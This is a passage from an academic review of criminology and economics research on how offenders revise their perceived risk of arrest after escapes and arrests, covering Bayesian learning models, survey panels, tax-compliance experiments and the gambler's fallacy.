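Williams and Hawkins (1986), in *Perceptual Research on General Deterrence*, criticised the student studies for their samples and for asking about mostly trivial offences. Students may revise their estimates of risk unusually often because they are young, trying things for the first time and hearing a lot about other students' escapes. Some may also have learned in a lecture how few crimes the police solve. The Nebraska interviews counter much of this criticism because they found the same negative relation for robbery and burglary among adults with an average age of 28.

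A long gap between interviews can hide a real deterrent effect. Williams and Hawkins argue that fear of arrest can stop someone from stealing only if she feels it at the time. An estimate she gave months earlier may be out of date by then. But the gap can't easily explain why the experiential effect was larger. The offences in the college study happened, on average, about six months after the first interview and six months before the second, so random drift in the estimates should have weakened both correlations about equally.

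The fall in perceived risk may also have come before the offence. Someone thinking of shoplifting might look around the shop, see that nobody is watching, lower her estimate of the risk and only then steal. Williams and Hawkins point out that this would be a failure of deterrence before the offence, even though it looks like an effect of experience. Interviews a year apart cannot distinguish the two explanations.

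Deterrence can be strong even when the experiential effect is large. Paternoster and colleagues concluded that perceived risk played almost no role in preventing minor crime among their students. But if people offend more because offending without consequences has made them less afraid of arrest, then that fear does affect their behaviour. Williams and Hawkins add that the threat of arrest may be one reason why friends and family disapprove of an offence. If so, controlling for their disapproval also removes part of the deterrent effect from the estimate.

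The theory is about people who offended without being caught, but the main analyses in the early studies grouped all offenders together. Paternoster and colleagues separated them in a footnote to *Perceived Risk and Social Control*. Of the 169 students who admitted an offence in the year before the first interview, 121 had gone undetected by the police, 40 had been stopped, questioned or taken to a police station without arrest, and eight had been arrested. The correlation between offending and perceived risk was −0.11 among the undetected, −0.24 among those the police had stopped and −0.35 among those arrested. The correlations were in the same order the following year, when the correlation for the ten students arrested was −0.56.

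They had expected arrest to weaken the relation, but there were too few arrests for them to draw a conclusion. The Nebraska results suggest a possible reason for the pattern. If ten students each have one arrest, those who committed more offences have a lower ratio of arrests to offences, so they should think the risk is lower. The correlation would then be strong even if each arrest had raised the student's estimate of the risk. Undetected students all have a ratio of zero and differ only in how many offences it is based on.

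The −0.11 matters more for the experiential effect because it comes from undetected students, the group the theory describes. It is small and could have arisen by chance. The following year's figure for undetected students, −0.16, was statistically significant but not much larger. Much of the −0.33 in the full sample must therefore come from differences between students who offended and students who did not, and these may have existed before any offending.

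Later research with repeated interviews makes it more likely that offending itself lowers people's estimate of the risk. Pogarsky used the National Youth Survey, a long-running survey of young Americans, and found that offending was associated with a fall in the perceived certainty of punishment for both stealing and attacking someone. Matsueda and colleagues, who did separate unpunished offenders from arrested ones, found lower estimates among those with more unpunished offences. The fall is therefore not limited to one university in 1975 or to minor offences.

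It is less clear that perceived risk falls in the way Bayesian updating requires. Pogarsky found that earlier offending did not weaken the influence of recent offending on perceived risk, though under Lochner's rule it should. Moral inhibition did weaken that influence, so people who disapproved of an offence changed their estimate less after committing it, but Lochner's formulas have no term for moral inhibition.

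## How much does an arrest raise the estimate, and for how long?

In most repeated surveys of the same people, an arrest raises the perceived risk of being caught by about 3 to 10 percentage points, and much of the rise seems to fade within a year. These surveys let researchers take people who started with the same estimate and then offended, and compare those who were arrested with those who weren't.

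### The size of the reaction

Lochner used two surveys of this kind. The larger one followed about 4,600 American boys who were 12 to 16 years old in 1997. Every year until 2000, the boys estimated the percent chance that they would be arrested if they stole a car. Their average estimate was 61%. They reported about one arrest for every ten thefts they committed of something worth more than $50, and the arrest rate for car theft in official figures, adjusted for unreported crimes, was also 10%. Even boys who had stolen a car in the past year put the risk at 45%.

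Lochner suggests that some boys may have estimated the chance that the police would ever catch a person who steals cars, perhaps repeatedly, instead of the chance of arrest for a single theft. In any one year, the number of boys arrested for theft was about a third of the number who had stolen something worth more than $50, which is closer to the boys' answers. They may also have imagined stealing a random car, whereas a thief picks one he can take safely.

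Changes in the boys' answers are easier to interpret than the level. Boys who had stolen something worth more than $50 in the past year lowered their estimate by 8.7 points compared with boys who had given the same answer a year earlier. An arrest for theft raised it by 9.3 points, so a boy who had stolen and been arrested ended up less than a point above a boy who had done neither. Lochner's explanation is that arrested boys had usually committed several thefts and got away with most of them. When he counted each theft and arrest separately, a theft lowered the estimate by 0.36 points and an arrest raised it by 3.6, so ten thefts cancelled out one arrest.

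These results partly answer an objection to the earlier student surveys, that offenders may have lowered their estimates before they offended. That could explain why thieves gave lower estimates, but not why arrested thieves gave higher estimates than thieves who escaped. The evidence that arrest raises the estimate is weaker than the evidence that escaping lowers it. When Lochner controlled for all fixed differences between the boys, the effect of an arrest was still about 10 points but no longer statistically significant.

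His second survey asked American men, mostly in their twenties, about four crimes in two interviews three years apart. An arrest for a property or violent crime raised a man's estimate of the risk for breaking into a building or vehicle by 18 points. For the other three crimes, the rise was between 7 and 12 points and could be due to chance. Fewer than 2% of the men had such an arrest, so all these figures are rough.

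### Arrests per crime

*Testing a Bayesian Learning Theory of Deterrence Among Serious Juvenile Offenders* (Anwar and Loughran, 2011) uses interviews with the young offenders from Philadelphia and Phoenix, conducted for the Pathways to Desistance project. The signal is the ratio of arrests to reported crimes, much as in the Nebraska study, so one arrest in ten crimes gives a signal of 0.1.

They found that a person who commits one crime and is arrested raises their estimate of the risk by "6.3 percent" compared with a person who isn't arrested, which could mean 6.3 percentage points or a relative increase of 6.3%. An estimate that would otherwise have been 50% would rise to about 56% under the first reading and about 53% under the second.

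If the 6.3 figure means percentage points, it is a plausible change for a Bayesian learner. When a prior carries as much weight as n past offences, an arrest on the next offence leaves the estimate 1/(n + 1) higher than an escape would. A difference of 6.3 points fits a prior with the weight of about 15 offences. These young people reported roughly eight to eleven offences a year, so they reacted as if they had less than two years of experience to go on. They may have given little weight to older experience, or the average may combine large reactions from novices with small ones from experienced offenders.

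Loughran and colleagues later estimated that an arrest raises the perceived risk by about 5%, divided by the number of crimes committed. One arrest in ten crimes would then add only half a percentage point. Bayes' rule gives a larger effect, because ten crimes provide more evidence than one and the signal should get more weight. If a person's prior belief carries as much weight as 15 offences, being caught once in ten crimes should leave their estimate 4 points higher than escaping all ten times. Anwar and Loughran found that people reacted more strongly to more informative signals, so simple division probably understates the effect for people who commit many crimes.

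Matsueda and colleagues used a similar ratio for 1,459 young people aged 11 to 20 from high-crime neighbourhoods in Denver. They divided the number of times the police had ever questioned or arrested a youth by the number of crimes the youth reported for the past year. The two periods don't match, but using only the past year's arrests gave similar results. The table shows how much higher or lower each group's estimate was than that of novices, who had neither offended nor had any contact with the police, after controlling for the estimate a year earlier.

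| Record | Theft (points) | Violence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Never caught, up to 2 offences | +1 | −2 |
| Never caught, 3 to 9 offences | −4 | −8 |
| Never caught, 10 or more offences | −10 | −11 |
| Caught for up to 5% of offences | −16 | −15 |
| Caught for 6% to 25% | −8 | −12 |
| Caught for more than 25% | −1 | −4 |

Perceived risk falls as unpunished offences accumulate and rises with the share of offences that led to police contact. Youths whom the police had caught for more than a quarter of their offences gave about the same estimates as novices, much like the convicted men in Nebraska.

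The lowest estimates came from youths the police had caught at least once, but most of them had probably escaped more often than the youths with no arrests, because a youth with one arrest needs at least 20 offences to have a ratio of arrests to offences of 5% or less. The 15-point gap in the theft column between youths with the lowest and highest ratios is not the effect of a single arrest, because the two groups also committed different amounts of crime.

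### How fast the effect fades

People in these surveys were arrested anywhere from a few days to a year or more before the interview. *Recency and decay effects in sanction risk updating* (2026) used the Pathways and Denver data to compare recent arrests with older ones. People arrested recently had raised their estimates by a relatively large amount. Among those arrested earlier in the period covered by the same interview, the rise was small and not statistically significant.

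When the effect of an arrest fades, an average over all arrests understates the first reaction. Suppose an arrest adds 12 points to the estimate and the effect halves every three months. If arrests happen evenly through the year, the average measured rise will be 6.5 points in a survey repeated every six months and 4 points in one repeated every year. Two studies could therefore get different results only because their surveys were spaced differently.

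Lochner's data also suggest that changes in a boy's estimate fade quickly. He first estimated that 30% of a change remained a year later. But some boys always give high answers and others always give low ones, which makes answers similar from year to year even if nobody remembers what he learned. After Lochner removed these fixed differences, the figure fell to 4%. At that rate, a 10-point rise would shrink to less than half a point in a year.

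This estimate is probably too low, because people's answers are noisy. A boy who always thinks the risk is about 50% may say 75% one year and 40% the next, which looks like forgetting even though his belief hasn't changed. When Lochner allowed for such measurement error, persistence rose to 0.40, so a 10-point rise would leave 4 points after one year and less than 2 after two. The margin of error for persistence runs from almost zero to more than 0.75. In the same model, the effect of an arrest was 5.8 points with a standard error of 17, so we can't tell from these estimates how long the effect of an arrest in particular lasts.

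The answers probably contain a lot of noise. Matsueda and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.33 between the Denver youths' answers in successive years. They note that a true correlation of 0.50 would produce roughly this figure if the question had a reliability of 0.70.

A study of people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973 also suggests that noise in the answers matters. Barnes, Moffitt and colleagues (2024), in *Using Risk of Crime Detection to Study Change*, analysed the answers of 985 of them at ages 18, 21, 26 and 38. Interviewers asked them how many times they would get caught if they committed a crime on ten different days, and the researchers averaged the answers for shoplifting, car theft, burglary and fraud. The averages at 26 and 38, twelve years apart, had a correlation of 0.57. Lochner's boys answered a single question, and their answers one year apart had a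 correlation of 0.32. Age may explain part of the difference, but averaging several answers also reduces noise.

Some of the fading in the 2026 study must be real, however. Random errors in people's answers would make the effects of both recent and older arrests harder to detect, but would not make the older ones look weaker. One possible reason for the fading, which the study draws from psychological research, is that people react to new information and then drift back towards their earlier beliefs. Another is that someone arrested ten months before the interview has had ten months to commit further crimes and get away with them, which would give him good grounds for lowering his estimate again. To separate the two, a researcher could compare people with the same numbers of arrests and crimes, some arrested early in the period and some late. The first kind of fading, a form of forgetting,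 would make the two groups' estimates differ, but Bayesian learning about a constant risk would not, because it gives the same estimate whatever the order of arrests and escapes.

Barnes and colleagues suggest that perceived risk is like a personality trait. Events may push it up or down for a while, but it tends to return to a person's usual level. In their sample, the average estimate rose by only about 4 points in 20 years. A conviction since the last interview was associated with a rise of 3.2 points. They didn't count this as support for learning because the p-value, 0.015, was above their threshold of 0.01, though below the more common 0.05. Some of these convictions were up to twelve years old by the time of the interview. If the effect of being caught mostly disappears within a year, such a study should find only a small average rise.

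### Who reacts most

All these figures are averages. In *Do individual characteristics explain variation in sanction risk updating*, Thomas, Loughran and Piquero (2013) extended Anwar and Loughran's model to examine whether personal traits explain differences in how people revise their estimates.

Experience is one likely source of difference, since Anwar and Loughran found that more experienced offenders reacted less to an arrest. Loughran and colleagues think that some people far along in a criminal career may not react at all. The Denver answers also became more stable with age. The correlation between answers one year apart was 0.25 among 11-year-olds and 0.45 among 15-year-olds. The younger children may still have had more to learn, or they may simply have answered less carefully.

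Pogarsky, Piquero and Paternoster found that an arrest raised high school students' estimates of the risk most when those estimates started low. This agrees with Bayes' rule, but it could also be partly an artefact of the scale, since a student who already puts the risk at 95% can raise it by only 5 percentage points.

Kaiser, Huss and Schaerff (2023), in *Differential updating and morality*, followed German adolescents and found that when the police detected a larger share of their offences, estimates of the risk rose more among those with weak morals than among those with strong morals. Adolescents with strong morals generally offend less and so have less evidence about the risk, which should have made their estimates rise more. Perhaps people who would not seriously consider stealing pay little attention to their chances of getting away with it.

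An arrest also seems to raise the perceived risk for crimes other than the one that led to it, but it is unclear how far this extends. Anwar and Loughran found that an arrest for an aggressive crime such as assault raised the perceived risk for both aggressive crimes and crimes committed for money, perhaps slightly more for aggressive crimes. Loughran and colleagues, in their later summary, describe the learning as specific to one type of crime. Anwar and Loughran's finding fits better with the Dunedin data, in which people who thought shoplifting was risky also tended to think the same of burglary and car theft. But Lochner found that arrests for petty offences generally had little effect on the men's estimates for serious crimes.

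### Is this Bayesian learning?

People change their estimates in the direction Bayes' rule requires, lowering them after escaping detection and raising them after an arrest. They react more strongly if the arrest is surprising. Most of the studies test little more than this. Matsueda and colleagues acknowledge that their data can only rule out the extreme possibility that mental shortcuts eliminate Bayesian learning altogether.

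Lochner's figures allow a stricter test of whether people follow Bayes' rule. If a person puts the risk of arrest at E, the rule implies that an arrest should change that estimate (1 − E)/E times as much as an escape does. Each theft lowered the boys' estimates by 0.36 points and each arrest raised them by 3.6, so a theft that led to an arrest raised them by about 3.2 points on balance, nine times as much as an unpunished theft lowered them. This ratio is right for someone who puts the risk at 10%, which is close to the actual arrest rate. But boys who had stolen something worth more than $50 put it at 50% on average, and at 50% an arrest and an escape should have equally large effects.

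Perhaps these boys judged the risk of a single theft realistically, but gave a higher number because they thought the question was about ever getting caught. Or an arrest may make a stronger impression than an uneventful theft, and so affect their estimate more than it should. Both effects are measured too imprecisely to show which explanation is right.

Lochner found that older boys' estimates matched local arrest rates no better than younger boys' did, though learning should also make people's estimates more accurate. In the Pathways study, frequent offenders gave lower estimates than occasional ones, and the gap had not narrowed after three years. Frequent offenders may be better at avoiding arrest, so the gap does not necessarily mean that they failed to learn.

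The fading is harder to explain with the simple Bayesian model, in which an arrest remains just as informative a year later. It would make sense if people believed that policing changes quickly, but none of these studies measured whether they did. Overall, the evidence supports the view that people adjust their estimates in the right direction, with some features of Bayesian updating, but it does not show that they follow Bayes' rule.

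### Is the change large enough to affect conduct?

If we take the survey answers at face value, one arrest has a small effect on offending. In Denver, a risk estimate 10 points higher was associated with 3% fewer thefts and 5% fewer violent acts over the following year. For the same difference, Lochner found reductions of nearly 4% for major theft and 7% for car theft among the boys, and of 7% to 12% for the four crimes in the older survey. An arrest that adds 6 points would therefore reduce offending by about 2% to 7%, and by less as the effect fades. The Czech drivers, by comparison, cut their speeding by a third after one ticket.

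Cautious people may both give high estimates and commit fewer crimes, without the estimate having any effect. To check this, Lochner tested whether the perceived risk of arrest for car theft also predicted smoking and drinking. It hardly did, which makes general caution a less likely explanation.

Noise in the answers probably also hides part of the effect. Lochner allowed for this noise and simulated a permanent 5-point rise in every boy's estimate, which cut the rate of major theft by about half. With the weakest effect within his margin of error, the fall would still have been around 15%. An arrest, however, seems to raise the estimate only temporarily. In the simulation, a one-time rise of 5 points at age 10 also reduced crime, but the effect disappeared after about five years.

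Lochner then raised the true risk of arrest by about a third and let the boys learn of the increase only from their own experience. Crime barely changed, because only about 15% of the boys who stole were arrested for theft, and an arrest did not change their estimates enough to matter much.

Lasting differences between people may matter more than what they learn from a single arrest. Barnes and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of the Dunedin cohort in which people who gave higher estimates at 18 reported committing less crime at 26, even after the researchers accounted for self-control and social background.

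An arrest may do least to deter offenders whose estimates are below the 30% level at which perceived risk began to matter in the Pathways study. If each arrest adds 6.3 points, someone who starts at 15% would need three arrests to pass that level, all before the effect of the first one faded.

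## Do people learn from what happens to others?

People do learn from what happens to others, but in surveys they seem to respond more when friends and relatives get away with an offence than when the police catch them. When inspectors catch one household or visit one firm, however, others connected to it often start to pay what they owe.

### One theory for two kinds of deterrence

Stafford and Warr (1993), in *Reconceptualization of General and Specific Deterrence*, argued that a single theory could cover both people who have been punished and the general public, because both groups learn from their own and other people's punishments and escapes. A woman who has never been fined for drink-driving may have driven drunk fifty times, and her view of the risk would then come from her own escapes as well as from the threat of the law.

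Stafford and Warr also suggested that escaping punishment may encourage crime more than punishment discourages it. Someone who has nearly always escaped may come to feel immune, and one arrest may not change her mind, as Bayes' rule would also predict.

The theory is hard to test because researchers have to ask people how often they and their friends have offended and how often each has been caught. They also have to ask people how likely they think they are to get caught and how likely they think others are, because the two can differ. A driver may believe that the police catch most drunk drivers but are unlikely to catch her because she knows the back roads.

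### Surveys of students, inmates and drivers

Paternoster and Piquero (1995), in *Reconceptualizing Deterrence*, gave a questionnaire to all the 10th-grade students, aged about 15 or 16, at nine high schools in and around a city in the southeastern United States. Perceived risk deterred the students from drinking and using marijuana, and this effect came from both their own experiences and what they knew of other people's.

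*Beyond Stafford and Warr's reconceptualization of deterrence* (Piquero and Pogarsky, 2002) surveyed 250 students at a large university in the American southwest and found that escaping punishment was associated with more offending, whether the students themselves or other people had escaped it. These experiences seemed to affect offending by changing perceived risk, as the theory requires. Impulsive students relied mainly on their own experience, while the rest gave more weight to what happened to others. Oddly, punishment was also associated with more offending.

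The theory did worse among inmates of a work release facility, who leave during the day for jobs. *Testing Deterrence Theory with Offenders* used a broader measure of other people's experiences than earlier tests had and covered several types of crime, but found no support for legal deterrence. Consequences outside the law, such as the disapproval of family or friends, seemed to matter more. The theory may have done worse here because all the inmates had been punished, so they differed less from one another than students do. Many probably also had long records and little left to learn about the risk of punishment.

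Three Australian studies applied the theory to drivers. *Applying Stafford and Warr's reconceptualization of deterrence theory to drug driving* (Watling, Palk and colleagues, 2010) surveyed 899 people after Queensland introduced random roadside drug tests. About a fifth had driven after taking drugs in the past six months. Those who had escaped punishment, or knew others who had, were more inclined to drug drive in future. Knowing someone who had been caught did not seem to be enough to deter people. *Does getting away with it count?* (Szogi, Darvell and colleagues, 2017) studied 1,257 drivers and found that the best predictor of drink-driving was having escaped punishment for it oneself. Drivers who knew of others being punished drove drunk more, not less. *An application of Stafford and Warr's reconceptualization of deterrence* (Freeman and Watson) studied repeat drink-drivers and found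 no association between drink-driving and other people's punishments or escapes.

These results support the theory less than they seem to. A driver can escape punishment for drink-driving only if she has driven drunk, so a count of her escapes is largely a count of her past offences. Escapes may therefore predict offending only because people who have driven drunk before tend to do it again.

Drink-drivers tend to have friends who drink and drive, so they are more likely to know someone who has been punished for it. Suppose the police catch one in ten drunk drivers. Someone with five friends who drive drunk has a 41% chance of knowing at least one who got caught, compared with 10% for someone with one such friend. Knowing a punished driver would then be associated with more drink-driving, even if every punishment deterred the driver's friends a little. This may have happened in Szogi's survey.

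### A brother's crimes and a brother's arrest

Repeated interviews reduce these problems. Lochner's survey of American boys included some pairs of brothers, so he could test whether one brother's crimes and arrests changed the other's estimate of the risk of arrest for car theft.

If a boy's brother had sold drugs in the past year, the boy's estimate of the risk of punishment fell by 8 to 11 points. A brother's theft of something worth more than $50 had no clear effect. When Lochner counted the number of thefts, each theft by a brother lowered the estimate by about 0.3 points, nearly as much as one of the boy's own, but that drop could be due to chance. A brother's arrest for theft did not clearly raise the estimate, which fell in most versions of the analysis.

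Two other studies found something similar. *Perceptual Change in the National Youth Survey* (Pogarsky, Kim and Paternoster, 2005) found that young people whose friends offended lowered their estimate of the risk for stealing, though not for attacking someone. Arrests had no effect on either estimate. *Direct and Indirect Experiential Effects in an Updating Model of Deterrence* (Wilson, Paternoster and Loughran, 2017) added family members' crimes and arrests to Anwar and Loughran's model, using the interviews with serious young offenders in Philadelphia and Phoenix. Perceived risk fell most among those whose relatives had committed crimes without getting arrested, but it seemed to fall even among those whose relatives had been arrested. As in the student survey, people with poor impulse control gave more weight to their own experience.

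The simplest explanation for why Lochner found no clear effect of a brother's arrest is that he had too few cases. Only 27% of the boys had a sibling in the survey, and fewer than 2% of boys were arrested for theft in a given year, so perhaps 20 boys a year had a brother with such an arrest. In one version of the analysis, a brother's arrest raised boys' estimate of the risk by 1.7 points, with a margin of error of about 16 points either way, a range that includes the 9-point rise after a boy's own arrest. In five of six versions, Lochner could not rule out that a brother's crimes and arrests mattered just as much as the boy's own. The effect of a brother's drug selling is also uncertain, since it shrank to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant once Lochner controlled for fixed differences between boys.

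Boys may also think that a brother's arrest shows only that he was careless. Lochner favours this explanation, and some of his other results support it. Boys' estimates of the risk of arrest were barely related to local arrest rates. Where the arrest rate for car theft was 10 points higher, their estimates were only 1.3 points higher, and most of this gap disappeared when he accounted for age, race and whether they lived in a metropolitan area. In his second survey, neighbourhood disorder and crime made no clear difference to young men's estimates. Neither did being the victim of a crime, although victims will often learn that the police never caught anyone. Lochner admits that this last test is not ideal, because the survey did not record whether anyone was arrested for the crime.

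Differences in individual risk can explain why other people's experiences have weak effects in general, but not why escapes would count for more than arrests. A brother's escape could be due to his skill, just as his arrest could be due to his carelessness. Boys who ignore his arrest for this reason should therefore ignore his escape too, unless they flatter themselves by assuming that they share his skill but not his carelessness.

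Offenders may talk about their escapes more than their arrests. A teenager who steals a phone may boast about it to his friends but keep quiet if the police come to his house. None of these studies measured what people told each other. This explanation is more plausible for friends than for brothers, since it must be hard to hide an arrest from someone living in the same home.

An arrest can also reveal earlier escapes. Suppose a boy has a Beta(1,4) prior, so he puts the risk at 20%, and assumes that he and his brother face the same risk. He then learns that the police have arrested his brother for theft, and that his brother had got away with nine earlier thefts. One arrest in ten thefts should lower the boy's estimate to 2/15, or about 13%. This could explain, without assuming that anyone made a mistake, why Wilson and colleagues found lower estimates even among people with arrested relatives.

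### Watching other taxpayers

In an experiment, the researcher can decide whose conduct people see, so it doesn't matter that people choose friends like themselves. In *Social dynamics in tax compliance*, Morreale, Mittone and Casal (2026) ran a 60-round tax game with 182 participants to test whether the habits people form during their first audits would pass to others who only watched them. Mittone had studied those habits in an earlier experiment.

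In each round, a player received 100 units of income and decided how much to declare. The tax was 20%, and a player caught under-declaring lost twice the tax she had evaded. Half of the participants played the first 30 rounds while the others watched, and then they swapped. The watchers saw what each player declared, but not the audits or fines. To keep them attentive, the experimenters paid them for correctly guessing the average declaration.

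Everyone knew that audits would take place in 15% of the rounds, which came to nine. Eight of the nine fell in the first half in some sessions and in the second half in the others. The second group therefore faced the opposite schedule from the people they had watched.

| Players | Audits they faced | Whom they had watched | Average declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 8 | Nobody | 48 |
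| Second group | 8 | Players who faced 1 audit and declared 34 | 31 |
| First group | 1 | Nobody | 34 |
| Second group | 1 | Players who faced 8 audits and declared 48 | 37 |

With eight audits, players who had watched heavy evasion declared 17 units less than players who had watched nobody. With one audit, players who had watched more honest taxpayers declared 37 units and players who had watched nobody declared 34, a difference that could be due to chance. Observation seems to have spread evasion much more than honesty. Morreale and colleagues see some persistence of honesty too, because the 37 units were not significantly less than the 48 declared by the taxpayers these players had watched. But the evidence for this is weak, because 37 was not significantly more than 34 either.

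The 17-unit gap could also have arisen because the second group, knowing that 30 rounds had passed, assumed that some of the audits were already over. If so, we would expect them to have declared less under the lax schedule too. They didn't, but the honest players they had watched could have offset the effect. Testing a group that waited for 30 rounds without seeing any declarations would help separate the effect of waiting from the effect of watching others.

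It is also doubtful that the watchers were learning about the risk of an audit. If the first group evaded heavily, a careful observer might have guessed that they had faced few audits. Since the total number of audits was fixed, she should then have expected more to come and declared more. The watchers may just have copied what seemed normal. Morreale and colleagues did not ask them how many audits they thought had taken place, and acknowledge that the design cannot separate beliefs about enforcement from social norms.

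### Inspections of neighbours and business contacts

Outside the laboratory, seeing others punished can clearly affect behaviour. *Enforcement Spillovers* (Rincke and Traxler, 2011) studied Austria's television licence fee, which many households evade and inspectors enforce door to door. Because inspectors may go where evasion is common, the study used differences in snowfall, which reduces inspections but is unrelated to households' honesty. For every three households that inspectors caught, one additional household started to pay.

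Letters can have a similar effect. In *Compliance Behavior in Networks* (2020), Drago, Mengel and Traxler used a field experiment that randomly varied the letters sent to suspected evaders of the same fee. Neighbours who had received no letter became more likely to pay, especially if they lived close to someone who had. They presumably heard about the letters in conversation, so people evidently pass on news of enforcement, even if offenders would sometimes prefer to keep it quiet.

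Boning, Guyton and colleagues (2020), in *Heard it through the grapevine*, found a weaker effect among American firms at risk of not handing over the taxes they withhold from wages. Tax officers visited some firms, chosen at random, and sent letters to others. Visited firms paid substantially more, and other clients of their tax preparers paid slightly more. But the visited firms' subsidiaries paid slightly less, and letters had no effect beyond the firms that received them. Perhaps the tax preparers learned from the visits and warned their other clients, whose own view of the risk may not have changed.

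Publicity can reach people who have no connection to anyone inspected. The Italian tax authorities sometimes carry out a "blitz", a cluster of surprise checks on businesses. The checks were broadly similar across blitzes, but some blitzes got much more media attention. *The Italian Blitz* (Battiston, Duncan and colleagues, 2016) compared changes in value added tax payments in two cities and found that publicity raised the amounts local sellers declared shortly afterwards.

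These studies may find an effect where the sibling data do not partly because an inspection gives more useful information than a brother's arrest. An inspector at a neighbour's door shows that inspectors are working in the street this week, which matters to everyone who lives there. The field studies also have many more cases, and weather or random selection rules out the explanation that similar people simply behave alike. But they measure payments, so they cannot show how much people's estimates of the risk changed.

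### Being told the official risk

If people learn unevenly from others, the authorities could try telling them the true risk. In a 2016 experiment within a national survey of 878 people, researchers gave a randomly chosen group the official arrest rates for white-collar crimes, then asked everyone about the risk of arrest for three offences, including tax fraud and insurance fraud. People revised their estimates when the figures conflicted with their earlier beliefs, much as Bayes' rule predicts. The figures also affected how sure they were of those estimates.

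Most people, though, overestimate the risk of being caught, so accurate information tends to reassure would-be offenders. Morreale and colleagues cite a survey in which firms in Uruguay put the chance of an audit at about 41%, when it was really about 12%. A tax office that corrected this mistake could collect less tax.

The survey experiment gives only weak evidence that such a correction changes conduct. The researchers reported an indirect effect, in which the figures changed perceived risk and perceived risk was associated with willingness to offend. But willingness to offend did not differ significantly between everyone who saw the figures and everyone who didn't, for any of the three offences. The link between perceived risk and willingness to offend also relies on ordinary differences between people, who may be cautious for other reasons.

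An official arrest rate is only an average and doesn't show what the police or the tax office are doing now. Sellers learned from the Italian blitz that inspectors were active in their city, but not how small the chance of a visit was. An authority that wants to deter people may therefore do better to publicise its inspections than its inspection rate, at least while most people still overestimate the rate.

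## Why do some punished offenders think they are less likely to be caught again?

By 2003, several studies had found that punished people estimated a lower risk of punishment than other people did and seemed more likely to offend again. Criminologists call this the positive punishment effect, where "positive" means only that punishment and offending rise together. It appeared in the survey described in the previous section, which asked 250 students how likely they would be to drive drunk.

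In *Can Punishment Encourage Offending?*, Pogarsky and Piquero (2003) examined two explanations for the lower estimates. The first is selection, in which the police mostly catch the most committed offenders, who thought the risk was low before they were punished and still think it lower than other people do afterward. The second is resetting, in which the punishment itself lowers the estimate because people believe they would have to be extremely unlucky to get caught twice. Punishment may still deter if selection is the whole explanation, but if people reset, catching them makes them bolder, at least for a while.

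### How selection can hide a rise

Suppose 100 committed offenders put the risk of arrest at 10% and commit ten offences a year, while 100 occasional offenders put it at 40% and commit one. The police detect 5% of offences, and being arrested adds 10 points to anyone's estimate. To keep things simple, escapes change nothing. After a year the groups look like this:

| | Arrested | Their estimate | Not arrested | Their estimate |
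|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed offenders | 40 | 20% | 60 | 10% |
| Occasional offenders | 5 | 50% | 95 | 40% |
| Everyone | 45 | 23% | 155 | 28% |

Arrest raised the estimate of every offender who was arrested, yet the arrested offenders as a group still give estimates 5 points lower than the rest. A researcher who compared committed offenders only with one another would find the 10-point rise. If resetting explained the gap, the arrested offenders would also give lower estimates within each row.

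Punished offenders can give lower estimates than people who have never offended, even if both started with the same beliefs. A driver with the Beta(1,4) prior from earlier puts the risk of being caught at 20%. She drives drunk 20 times, and the police catch her the last time. Her 19 escapes should lower her estimate to about 4%, and the arrest should raise it to 8%. A student with the same prior who has never driven drunk would still say 20%, so in a survey the punished driver would give the lower estimate.

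Some committed offenders may also have little to learn from an arrest. Matsueda and colleagues cite the sociologist Jack Katz, who found that amateur shoplifters are typically shocked by an arrest and give up stealing, while professionals see it as a "cost of doing business". A later survey of punished people who still steal would therefore find mostly professionals.

### What the drink-driving study found

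Pogarsky and Piquero tested the two explanations on drink-driving, in what they called a preliminary investigation. According to the US Justice Department's summary, the results did not positively identify either explanation. *Sometimes Ignorance is Bliss* (Piquero, Piquero and colleagues, 2011) later described resetting as something this line of research had found, especially for offences that the police rarely detect. That account is more confident than the department's summary, and it comes from a team that included Alex Piquero, who had worked on the original study.

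Lochner lists the 2003 study among those that ask people about their intentions, or how likely they would be to offend in a given situation, instead of recording what they later do. Even a clear result would therefore not have shown whether punished drivers drove drunk more often. Bouffard, Niebuhr and Exum (2017), in *Examining specific deterrence effects on DWI among serious offenders*, complain more broadly that research on punishment for drink-driving often relies on people who are not offenders and often fails to examine how past punishments relate to later estimates of the risk.

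### The gambler's fallacy

Resetting relies on the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that an independent chance event is less likely just after it has happened. If a fair coin comes up tails nine times in a row, the chance of heads on the next toss is still one half. Many people feel that heads is due because ten tails in a row is very rare, with a chance of 1 in 1,024, but nine tails followed by a head is exactly as rare. Over thousands of tosses, the share of heads does approach one half, but that is because the nine tails become a tiny fraction of the total, not because extra heads make up for them.

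An offender can make the same mistake. If the police have a 10% chance of catching her each time she offends, the chance that they will catch her for both of her next two offences is 1%. Once they have caught her for the first, the chance that they will catch her for the second is still 10%. If she thinks it is 1%, she will feel much safer than she is.

Matsueda and colleagues point out that the fallacy can also raise perceived risk, because someone who keeps getting away with crime may come to think an arrest is due. If the risk is a constant 10%, each offence is like drawing a card from a pack of ten, one of which is marked "caught", and then shuffling it back in. Someone who commits the fallacy reasons as if the drawn cards stayed out of the pack, so being caught seems to remove the risk and each escape seems to increase it. The table compares this person with someone who knows that the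 risk is 10% and with a Bayesian learner who starts from a Beta(1,9) prior. All three start with an estimate of 10%.

| Experience so far | Knows the risk | Bayesian learner | Gambler's fallacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Caught on the first offence | 10% | 18% | 0% |
| Five escapes | 10% | 7% | 20% |
| Eight escapes | 10% | 6% | 50% |

Few people would go all the way to 0%, so the direction of each change matters more than its size. A Bayesian learner raises her estimate of the risk after getting caught and lowers it after escaping, while someone who commits the fallacy does the opposite.

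Piquero and colleagues describe resetting as a return to an earlier and probably lower estimate. In the card example, the offender would reshuffle all the cards after getting caught and start again at 10%. Her estimate would fall only if a run of escapes had already pushed it above 10%. This milder version of resetting depends on both halves of the fallacy, so evidence that escapes lower people's estimates counts against it too.

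A self-serving bias could also leave punished offenders with low estimates of their risk of being caught. An offender who credits her escapes to skill and blames her arrest on bad luck will lower her estimate after each escape and hardly change it after the arrest. Researchers can distinguish the two biases by looking at long runs of escapes, which should make an offender feel safer if she is self-serving but more likely to be caught if she commits the gambler's fallacy.

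### A second speeding ticket tomorrow

Piquero and colleagues looked for resetting in a telephone survey of 420 American adults in late 2009. They asked people to imagine getting a speeding ticket today and to estimate the chance of getting another one tomorrow. About 48% said there was no chance, and about 3% said another ticket was certain. Piquero and colleagues counted every answer of zero as resetting, reasoning that the chance can't be zero for someone who has just been caught.

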